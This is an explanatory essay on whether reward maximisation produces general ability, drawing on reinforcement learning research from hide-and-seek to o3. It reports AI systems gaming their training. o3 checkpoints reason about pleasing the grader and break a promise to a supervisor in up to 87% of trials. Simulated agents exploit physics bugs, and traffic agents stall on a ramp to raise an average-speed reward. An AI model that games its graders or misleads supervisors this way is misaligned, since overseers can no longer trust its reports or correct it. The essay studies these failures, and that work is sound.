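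Turner also thinks that a robot that cares about clearing up rubbish would refuse to press its own reward button, because it could foresee that pressing would train it to care about pressing instead, leaving the rubbish on the floor. That might hold for a robot able to think about its own training. For earlier stages, he advises keeping the button out of reach, which implies that a robot that pressed it by chance could learn to care about pressing it.

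### The premise both sides need

The 2021 paper's main argument covers only behaviour that maximises reward. To conclude that trained agents will have the abilities this behaviour requires, one must also accept the paper's separate conjecture about learning, or at least assume that training brings agents close enough to maximum reward to need those abilities.

The critics' argument needs the same extra step. If tampering earns the most reward, a perfect maximiser would tamper. But a trained agent will tamper only if it tries tampering during training, or if it can work out without trying that tampering would earn more reward and cares enough about reward to act on that. Cohen and colleagues supply this step by assuming that the agent tests hypotheses about its reward.

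The premise is more plausible for some behaviours than for others. A squirrel with a slightly better memory finds slightly more nuts, so trial and error can improve its memory gradually. A robot gets no reward for typing half of the tablet's password, so it cannot learn the password in the same gradual way. On this reasoning, training should produce useful abilities well before it produces tampering, which favours the 2021 paper over its critics.

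But hiding the mess also earns reward gradually, since each dirty pan pushed into a cupboard raises the inspector's score a little. A robot can learn the habit without any interest in its score, so Turner's argument gives little reason to think ordinary reward hacking won't happen. It does challenge the prediction that a trained agent will look for any way at all to raise its reward.

### Agents that plan, and agents that explore more

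Turner's argument is weakest for agents that plan. A robot that can predict the inspector's score for a plan can consider locking the door, predict a 9 and do it without ever having tried it before. AlphaZero is close to this, because its search can find winning moves it has never played. Turner believes his main lessons carry over to planning agents, though he expects the set-up to affect which values they acquire.

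A planner still maximises the reward it predicts, and a learned prediction can be wrong, just as a learned habit can. If every high score in training came with an empty table, the robot might predict a high score for removing the dinner plates. AlphaZero avoids this error at the end of a game because its designers gave it the rules for scoring the result. Turner grants that AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises reward by definition, would take control of its reward, but he doubts that real training methods produce agents close to it.

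More exploration also narrows the gap. Mathematicians have proved that some learning methods will reach the best policy under suitable conditions. Turner replies that these conditions fail in the real world, where an AI that tried every action at least once would quickly destroy itself. He is right about a robot among knives and gas taps, but a simulated robot can restart after a fatal mistake. Over ten million simulated runs, it would almost certainly try the one-in-a-million sequence at least once, and the update could begin to favour that sequence.

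Some of the disagreement is about words. Turner challenged Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, after a talk in which Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximisers. A commenter on Turner's essay suggested that the two were talking about different things, because training searches for a policy that gets as much reward as possible, but the policy it finds need not aim for reward itself. Turner thought Bengio meant the trained policies, because Bengio's next slide cited Cohen and colleagues.

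The 2021 paper is compatible with much of this, because Silver and colleagues say only that abilities "can be understood as" serving reward, which doesn't require the agent to want reward. They also allow the agent's internal reward to differ from the design goal, but that concerns the gap between what the designer wants and what the agent receives. Turner describes a gap between what the agent receives and what it comes to pursue, and choosing a better internal reward doesn't close it.

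### Evolution and human drives

Both sides cite evolution. Turner points out that natural selection favoured reproductive fitness but didn't produce creatures that pursue it. People who use contraception are an example. Silver and colleagues count reproductive success as a reward that led to intelligence, and add that each animal learns during its life by maximising a different, intrinsic reward that serves reproduction.

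These uses of the example are compatible. Selection for genetic fitness, a single simple quantity, led to language and planning in people who mostly care about food, friends and children. The example therefore supports the claim that reward can produce abilities and undermines the inference from what earned the reward to what the agent wants. It is only one case, though, and can't show how often agents want something other than what earned them reward. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not have aimed at it.

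Learning within a lifetime may be a better comparison. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) notes that people are born with very few specific goals, such as suckling, and learn the rest from feedback. Turner thinks this is why most people don't seek out addictive drugs, however rewarding the drugs would be. They have already learned to care about other things, such as their dogs, and addiction would get in the way.

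He also considers humans the strongest evidence against his view, because some people care strongly about reward and many seem to care about it a little. He suspects that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of eating a pizza, with no actual pizza, over a pizza that gave them no pleasure. He concludes that an agent might learn to value reward, probably as a secondary aim, but only after learning to value other things.

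### Language models that already know about graders

That order of events is doubtful for language models. Before reinforcement learning begins, they are trained on text about rewards, tests and graders (the automated processes that score their answers). Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about the grader from the start. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case.

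*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studied OpenAI's o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. It looked for "metagaming", or reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task. Metagaming became more common over the training run, both on difficult engineering tasks and on alignment tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in one test metagaming grew steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length. In another test, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation".

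Successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments over the same period, so the model was not just learning to talk about cheating that already worked. By the time OpenAI released o3, later training had cut metagaming from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, but only from 62.1% to 58.3% in an impossible coding task. The researchers can't yet tell whether the large drop reflects better motives or the model no longer writing such thoughts down.

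Written reasoning is also poor evidence of what a model pursues. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* is sceptical of the published transcripts. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that responds to almost any mention of reward with layers of guesses about what its testers want it to think, which "permits nearly any interpretation".

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoided relying on what the model wrote. They changed what it believed about its grader and measured whether its behaviour changed too. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents the preferences were swapped. If *R* is how often a copy uses style *f*, the measure is

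$$R(\text{grader prefers } f,\ \text{users do not}) - R(\text{users prefer } f,\ \text{grader does not})$$

Setting the grader against the users matters because a model that had learned only that the grader liked a style might assume that users liked it too, and adopt it to please them. Across four checkpoints (saved versions) of o3 from the same capabilities training, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow. When the documents instead set users against OpenAI's leadership, with no mention of the grader, the gap between those two changed comparatively little.

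In a more serious test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. One copy had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. They broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
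|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The copy that broke its promise 9% of the time bears most directly on Turner's definition. It believed that its developers wanted the task done, yet it usually kept its promise, which it believed the grader preferred. This comes close to choosing reward over completing the task. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general, but the other late copy had read similar material and broke its promise 87% of the time.

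The evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and from checkpoints without safety training. A model might satisfy its grader to protect some other aim, so the evidence also doesn't show that o3 valued reward for its own sake, which is the claim Turner doubted. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, showed internal signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

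A designer can correct a robot that clears away clean plates by laying the table during training and penalising the mistake. A model that follows its grader is harder to correct. In each new situation she adds, the model will do whatever it expects the grader to reward, so training won't penalise it as long as it guesses correctly.

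## Do simple rewards in rich environments produce broad abilities?

Language models such as o3 are a poor test of whether reward produces ability, because they learn from human text first. AlphaZero had no such help, but it played on a board with known rules. Other researchers have tried to get closer to what Silver and colleagues describe, an agent with a simple reward in a complicated world, but most of them supplied a good deal besides the reward.

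### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents play hide-and-seek in an arena with walls, movable boxes and ramps. Hiders get a reward of +1 while the whole team is out of sight and −1 while a seeker can see any of them, and seekers get the opposite. Neither team gets a reward during the hiders' head start. Neither team is rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

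The teams trained against each other, so each new strategy gave the other side a new problem to solve:

| Games played (approximate) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start of training | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them in place |
| 100 million | Seekers drag ramps to the forts and jump in |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there |
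| 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the fort |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the sequence to end when the hiders locked the ramps away. Agents can ride a box, which the researchers call surfing, because they can push themselves along without touching the floor, and any box they hold moves with them. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the forts but not the surfing.

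The most direct evidence on the 2021 hypothesis comes from changing the arena while keeping the reward the same. With randomly placed walls, all six stages appeared even when each team had one player and the number of boxes never varied. Without walls, the same small teams reached only two stages, and larger teams with a varying number of boxes reached four. The researchers set the amount of variety before counting the strategies, which avoids the critics' complaint that defenders can call an environment "rich" after seeing what an agent learned in it. The same reward produced more skills in a more varied environment. But much of that variety came from a new layout in each game, so the experiment supports the benefit of a broad training distribution as much as that of a single rich world.

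The agents also had help. They received the positions, speeds and sizes of the objects they could see, so they didn't have to learn to interpret images. They had ready-made actions for grabbing and locking objects. During training, the value function that estimated their future reward received information about the whole arena, including what the agents couldn't see. When Baker and colleagues limited it to each agent's own view, agents trained with the same amount of computation developed no strategies beyond the seekers' use of ramps.

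To test whether the skills transferred, the researchers retrained the agents on five other tasks in the same kind of arena. Experience of hide-and-seek helped slightly on three of them. On a task that involved building a shelter around a post, the hide-and-seek agents learned slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, although they had built shelters for millions of games. In another test, agents had to keep track of how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall on each side. They were extremely good at this early in training, when they could only run and chase, but they later lost the ability. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were tangled together in the network, which made them hard to reuse.

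Hide-and-seek therefore shows that a simple reward can produce tool use and teamwork without rewarding either directly. It gives much weaker support for broad ability, which would require agents to reuse their skills in new tasks. For example, a squirrel that learned to dig while burying nuts should be able to dig when making a nest, without learning the skill again.

### The exploits and the added penalty

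The same reward produced both skills the researchers hoped for and tricks they would rather have prevented. According to Packt Hub, some hiders learned to pick up a box and run away with it endlessly unless the researchers added a penalty for leaving the play area. Other hiders exploited the simulated physics to push ramps out of the arena. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. OpenAI commented that agents quite often exploit an environment or its physics engine in unintended ways.

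The final reward included a penalty of −10 for agents that strayed too far outside the arena, ten times the penalty for being seen. This was a small addition, but someone had to know what could go wrong before writing it. In the main arena, the penalty didn't apply to objects the agents moved, but in a simpler version the researchers also penalised agents for taking objects outside.

In another variant, the hiders had to protect food from the seekers. Baker and colleagues hoped for large forts around the food, but the hiders used their head start to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. This takes planning and coordination, so it still counts in favour of the 2021 hypothesis.

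### Winning as the only reward

Dota 2 is a computer game in which two teams of five characters each try to destroy the other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in April 2019 and won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public. It made about 20,000 decisions in a game, while a chess game usually lasts about 80 moves. It learned by playing against itself for 180 days, spread over ten months.

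The designers wanted the agent to win, but they did not reward only winning. Their reward had 21 entries, including these:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |
| Losing a hero | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |

The designers penalized killing an enemy because a kill also brings so much gold and experience that they wanted to reduce the total reward. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes grow stronger and late events would otherwise have dominated training. A barracks destroyed after half an hour earned about 1.3 points instead of 6. Separate hand-written rules determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve, and controlled the courier that delivered goods. The agent could play only 17 of the game's 117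 heroes.

OpenAI twice tested whether the agent needed such a detailed reward. OpenAI (2018) trained an earlier agent for one-against-one games with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Training was about ten times slower than with the detailed reward and stalled for a while in the middle. The agent reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating of playing strength, which was about semi-professional level. The best agent trained with the detailed reward reached 90.

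The later test used the five-player game on a smaller scale than the main project. Berner and colleagues gave the agent the win-only reward and lengthened its horizon from three minutes to an hour by raising the discount factor to 0.99996, so that a win could still affect decisions made near the start. The agent reached a TrueSkill of 155, while a program with hand-written tactics scored about 100. It needed much more experience than an agent with the detailed reward and played the early game less well, but it learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

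These results support the claim that a simple reward is enough to learn a complicated skill, but training took much longer. If the tenfold slowdown had applied to the main project, 180 days of training would have become almost five years. The 2021 paper makes no claim about how quickly agents learn, so the slowdown doesn't contradict it. But the slowdown explains why engineers keep adding to simple rewards, even though each addition can draw the agent away from the intended goal.

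Longer training can sometimes make an added reward unnecessary. OpenAI had given its one-against-one agent a special reward for "creep blocking", or standing in the way of its own computer-controlled soldiers to slow them down. A researcher later left a two-against-two agent training while he was on holiday and returned to find that it had learned creep blocking without any reward for it.

The project also showed that strong performance is little evidence that an agent's reward is correct. An early version of OpenAI Five beat amateur players even though a bug in its training gave it a large negative reward for reaching level 25, so its success did not alert the developers to the error.

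### Agents that receive their goals as instructions

Hide-and-seek and Dota 2 each have one goal that never changes. In 2021 DeepMind tried for wider abilities with XLand, a system that generates three-dimensional worlds and games for agents to play in them. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, explain how its goals work. Each goal combines simple relations such as being near, holding or seeing something. For example, an agent might have to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. If *g* is the goal and *s* the state of the world, the reward is

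$$r_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ is true in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives *g* as an input along with its view of the world, and can behave differently for different goals.

The resulting agent earned some reward in every test task that a human could solve. It did well at hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which it had never played in training. It also showed some generally useful habits, such as trying things out until it recognised that it had met its goal. On some new tasks, another half-hour of training improved it drastically, while agents that started from scratch often failed completely. These results are much better evidence of broad abilities than the hide-and-seek transfer tests.

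The goal inputs make it harder to attribute the XLand agent's abilities to one simple reward. One could describe the whole system as having a single reward, +1 whenever the current instruction is satisfied, which is as short as the reward for collecting pebbles. But the pebble collector has to learn navigation because the pebbles are far away, whereas the XLand agent learns to find purple spheres because the system generated a goal that mentions them. The designers wrote the language of goals and the checks that decide whether each goal is met. A family could train a kitchen robot this way only if they had an automatic check for every instruction they might give, including ones that are hard to check, such as "don't upset your grandmother".

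In XLand, Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of training tasks did not succeed. Their system kept changing the tasks to suit the agents' progress, trained several agents at once, and had each generation start by imitating the one before. They describe their aim as improving each generation on the last rather than maximising a single objective.

DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team extended this work in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). The new version of XLand had more than 10^40 possible tasks, many with hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might make both disappear and a purple cube appear. The agent, AdA, had several short attempts at each task and remembered what happened in earlier ones. On tasks it had never seen, it worked out the rules within minutes by experimenting, about as quickly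 as trained human players. Its network's weights didn't change during these attempts, so training had in effect taught it how to learn.

AdA had similar help from its designers. Most tasks drawn at random were too easy or too hard, so an automatic curriculum selected tasks at the edge of AdA's ability. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a smaller agent that had already trained on its own. Its memory design mattered too, because a standard recurrent network, which carries a summary of the past from step to step, could not adapt in this way. In hide-and-seek, the opponents supplied the curriculum by improving. The food in a forest doesn't adjust to a young squirrel's ability, so an agent with one reward in a natural environment may get no comparable help.

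### What many goals reveal about an agent

*General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, proves a theorem about agents that accept many goals, like those in XLand. An agent's choices between goals reveal what it expects to happen.

Suppose a kitchen robot drops a tray on 30% of its trips. Its owner asks it to make ten trips and lets it choose between two goals: dropping the tray at most *k* times, or dropping it more than *k* times. If the robot picks the goal it is more likely to achieve, it will choose "more than" when *k* is 2, because the chance of at least three drops is about 62%. When *k* is 3, it will choose "at most", which has a chance of about 65%. This switch shows that the robot expects about three drops in ten trips. With 1,000 trips, the switch would come near 300, which gives a more precise estimate of the drop rate. Repeating this for every action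 and outcome recovers the robot's whole model of the kitchen.

The theorem requires only that the agent does well enough at goals that take many steps. The agent doesn't have to plan explicitly or have a separate component for predictions. Richens and colleagues also show that success at goals only one step ahead would not guarantee that the agent has a model.

The proof works only if someone can offer the agent different goals. An experimenter could try this with XLand's agents, which accept goals but are far from perfect at meeting them. Nobody can do it with a hide-and-seek seeker, which takes no instructions. The seeker must have learned something about how boxes move, but the theorem doesn't show how much. The theorem therefore gives only limited support to a hypothesis about a single reward.

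### Starting from a model that has read the web

The most influential recent example of broad skills from a simple reward is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Guo, Yang and colleagues described it in a preprint in January 2025 and in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, published in *Nature* that September. The model was trained on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming. It earned a verifiable reward for correct answers and working programs, and another reward for putting its reasoning in the required format. During this training, nobody showed it examples of good reasoning or scored its reasoning steps.

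Its average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in the *Nature* version (71.0% in the preprint). Taking the most common of many answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. During training, the model began to write much longer solutions, check its work and try a different approach when the first one failed. It also mixed languages and wrote reasoning that was hard to read, and the reward did not penalize either.

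This seems to fit the 2021 hypothesis, since nobody asked for self-checking and it emerged because it led to more correct answers. But DeepSeek started from a model that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, including a lot of mathematics and examples of people checking their work and changing their minds. The model's initial score was 15.6%, so it already wrote some correct answers for training to favour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is strong evidence that reward can greatly improve a system that already has broad knowledge, but it can't show that reward would have produced that knowledge.

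### New abilities or more reliable old ones

Researchers also disagree about whether this kind of training adds anything new. They often measure a model by its chance of solving a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If it solves the problem with probability *p* each time, that chance is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a model solves one problem 10% of the time and a harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second.

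| | One attempt per problem | 256 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

These figures are averages over the two problems. Training has made the model far better at answering correctly on the first attempt, but with many attempts it can solve fewer problems than before training.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The original models could already produce most of the solutions that the trained models found. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training made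 existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Learning from a stronger model's answers, by contrast, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at Nvidia replied the same year in *ProRL*, arguing that other researchers had stopped training too soon and used too narrow a range of problems. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on about 136,000 problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. On some tasks, the trained model learned to solve problems that the original model failed to solve however many times it tried. The improvement tended to be largest where the original model had been weakest. They also needed extra measures to keep training stable, such as periodically resetting the reference model that limits how far the trained model can drift.

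Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) raised a different objection in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. A model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially when the answer is a small whole number. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage over the base models even with many attempts. This is a good reason to distrust the original comparison in mathematics, but less so in programming, where a lucky guess rarely passes a full set of tests.

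An experiment with invented skills avoids some of these problems. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), Yuan and colleagues taught a model a set of made-up operations, each with a meaningless name, on strings of letters. They then rewarded it for correctly applying two operations in a row. The model learned to handle longer chains than any it had been rewarded for, but a model rewarded only for single operations did not. Since the operations were invented, the model could not have seen these combinations in the text it was originally trained on.

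I find this the most convincing of the replies. It suggests that both sides are partly right. Reward can teach a model to combine skills in new ways, as AlphaZero combined legal moves into openings, and a new combination is a new ability in the ordinary sense. But Yuan and colleagues had to teach the basic operations first, and DeepSeek's model first learned mathematics from human text. These experiments don't show whether a simple reward could also teach the basic skills, which the 2021 paper claims it could.

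### Learning without human data

Silver and Sutton have each started a company to pursue learning from experience. Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, he thinks large language models have a fundamental limit because they are built on human knowledge. His company's goal is to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. Success would be the most direct evidence yet for the 2021 hypothesis, because the system's abilities could not have come from human text.

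News about the company has so far concerned money, computers and staff. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, reports a June deal for the computing power to build what the company calls "superlearners". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, put the company's value at $5 billion in September and described its approach as the one behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. One of the new cofounders, Wojciech Czarnecki, co-wrote the XLand paper. An investor's valuation is not evidence for the hypothesis; such evidence would require an experiment with a simple reward, fixed in advance, and a report of which abilities developed and what else the designers had supplied.

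Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with his former student Khurram Javed. He considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab*, and wants agents that keep learning while they operate. Nichols (2026) reports in *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* that the lab hopes one day to run an agent on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. An agent that learns throughout its life must also keep its old skills as it picks up new ones. The hide-and-seek agents failed to do this when they lost their ability to keep track of hidden boxes. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this problem "totally curable", but that is a prediction about the methods of a lab that is only a few months old.

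Sutton and Javed also believe the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. They call this the "big world hypothesis." If they are right, no simulator can fully replace the real world as a rich environment. An agent would then have to gain much of its experience in real time, too slowly to play the 380 million games that hide-and-seek agents needed before they learned to surf.

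## Does wider training bring behaviour closer to what was intended?

Training in many varied worlds helped DeepMind's XLand agents cope with games they had never played. Whether such training can also bring an agent's behaviour closer to what its designer intended, and so make up for an imprecise reward, depends on why the behaviour differs from the intention.

Sometimes the reward is right, but training lets an agent with a different goal score just as well, as happened with the robot that cleared clean plates off the dinner table. In other cases the reward itself is wrong, as when an inspector gives the top score to a kitchen that nobody is allowed to use. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these errors by the agent's score. An agent that exploits a wrong reward scores highly on it, while an agent that learned the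 wrong goal from a right reward scores badly once the situation changes.

### A coin that never moved

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, dodges obstacles and collects a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test how well agents handle unseen levels, so a program can generate as many levels as researchers want, with widely varying difficulty.

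Langosco and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. When the researchers let an agent pass through the end wall, it ran through all 114 times it got there. Yet the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, whether or not a coin was there, so the agent had learned one substitute for the coin in its actions and another in its reward estimates.

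An agent can also pick up coins by accident, which makes this failure easy to miss. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in a small share of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also reports that agents trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20% of each level went on to collect coins placed anywhere.

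### Which variety counts

Suppose a share *p* of training episodes separates the right goal from the wrong one, and that an agent with the wrong goal loses *d* points in each of those episodes. In all the others the two goals earn the same. The average advantage of the right goal is then

$$p \times d + (1-p) \times 0 = p\,d$$

In CoinRun the coin was worth 10 points. If an agent that only runs right still gets a moved coin about 59% of the time, it loses about 4 points per moved-coin level compared with an agent that always gets the coin. When 2% of levels have moved coins, the pressure towards the intended goal averages 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points per level. This is less than 1% of the available reward, but it was enough to change what the agents learned. If the coin is always at the end, there is no such pressure, even with 100,000 different levels.

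The formula does not include the number of levels. New obstacles and scenery can teach an agent to run and jump better, but they don't teach it to seek the coin. Similarly, a family's robot trained in a thousand kitchens with different tables and crockery would still clear away clean plates if every plate in its training had been dirty.

When training does not favour one goal over another, the goal an agent learns depends on what is easier for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, a preference that could not be deduced from the reward. The order of training can also matter. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained on two goals in turn valued the same features differently depending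 on which goal came first.

A small loss of reward can also be too little to change an agent's behaviour. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching cheese and gradually widened the area around the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until that area was quite large, even though this already reduced its reward.

### Searching for the situations that matter

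A designer who knew which situations separated the goals could add more of them. Usually she doesn't know, because she hasn't thought of the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose finding these situations through regret, the difference between the best return possible in a level and the return the agent gets:

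$$\text{regret}(\pi, \ell) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \ell) - V(\pi, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is a level and *V* is the expected return. A simulated mouse that always runs to the top left corner of a maze has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that trains the mouse on high-regret levels will therefore keep placing the cheese elsewhere, even if nobody foresaw that the mouse might learn to seek the corner. Choosing the levels with the lowest scores would be less useful, because the program might fill training with unsolvable mazes. Those have zero regret, since even the best possible mouse scores nothing.

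Abdel Sadek and colleagues first prove that ordinary training can fail. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a fraction *p* of levels separate the intended goal from the wrong one. Pursuing the wrong goal then lowers the average return by at most *p*. Real training stops short of the best possible policy. If it stops within 0.05 of the best return and only 3% of levels separate the goals, a mouse that ignores the cheese may look fully trained. If the mouse then faces mazes where 90% of levels separate the goals, and the wrong goal lowers its return by more than 0.8 in each of those levels, its average return will be more than 0.72 below the best possible.

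Their alternative is to minimise the agent's highest regret across all possible mixes of levels. If training gets within 0.05 of that minimum and the agent can see the whole level, its return will be within 0.05 of the best possible on any mix of those levels.

They tested these ideas in three sets of mazes, changing the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%. The standard method, domain randomisation, draws levels from a fixed mix. It needed roughly these shares before agents learned the right goal:

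| Rewarded goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the cheese, usually in a corner | Reach the corner | 10% |
| Reach the cheese, usually on a dish | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Open chests with keys | Collect keys | 10% |

The regret-based methods stored high-regret levels and trained on them repeatedly. In the corner maze, all of them worked when only 1% of levels separated the goals. The best method also edited levels to make new ones and used a maze-solving program to calculate the highest possible return. It worked in all three sets at every nonzero share of levels that separated the goals, including one in 100,000.

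A real kitchen has no solver to work out the highest possible return. Without a solver, the methods used the agent's best score in a level as their estimate, which is too low if the agent has never found the right behaviour. In the mazes with keys and chests, this made the level-editing method perform worse than domain randomisation. The search also can't use situations that never arise, so when no training level separated the goals, the editing method succeeded only if its edits could create levels that did.

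Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable in the separating levels, and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases. If the reward is wrong, searching by regret can make behaviour worse. In the bare kitchen from the earlier example, a robot that cleaned had zero regret, because no other behaviour scored more than 7. In the full house its regret was 2, because keeping people out scored 9. A program that chose situations by regret would train the robot in the full house until it learned to lock people out.

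### When the reward itself is wrong

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine wrong rewards for four simulated settings. They trained agents on each one and scored the results with a separate true reward. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by using networks 100 to 10,000 times as large.

| Setting | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell | Fell suddenly |
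|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | yes | yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Too small a penalty for harm to health | no | no |
| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | yes | yes |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
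| Riverraid, an Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | no | no |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk in place of cost | yes | no |

The reward for average speed shows how a sudden change can happen. The agent controls a car that has to join a busy highway. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars on the highway slow from 30 to 25 metres per second to let in a car travelling at 20. The average speed of all 21 is about 24.8. If the car stops on the ramp instead, the others keep travelling at 30 and the average rises to about 28.6, but the stopped car's passengers never reach their destination.

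A designer who had tested only small networks would have seen agents that merged properly. Comparing the two rewards would not have revealed the problem either, because they were positively correlated in most settings, including some where the true reward fell. Only the average-speed reward was negatively correlated with the true reward.

Four of the nine flawed rewards did no harm as the networks grew. In Riverraid, larger networks trained to survive without shooting also scored more points, because they passed more checkpoints. But harm can depend on whether the agent becomes more capable through a larger network or through longer training. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the reward that underweighted smooth movement, its true reward rose at first and then fell.

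The insulin result is open to dispute. The larger networks gave patients more insulin and lowered their risk of a dangerous drop in blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they chose the total cost of treatment as the true reward. A patient who could afford the insulin might prefer the reward the networks were trained on.

Pan and colleagues varied the agents' abilities but not the environments, so their results don't directly show the effect of more varied environments. They do suggest that if wider training makes agents more capable, and more capable agents exploit a wrong reward more effectively, then wider training could indirectly take behaviour further from what the designer intended.

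### The same mistake in every kitchen

In the full house, hiding the mess scored 8 and cleaning scored 7. If every inspector has the same blind spot, hiding leads by 1 point in one kitchen and by the same average margin over 10,000 kitchens. Each additional kitchen rewards the wrong behaviour again, whereas extra variety could help in CoinRun because pursuing the wrong goal earned less reward on some levels.

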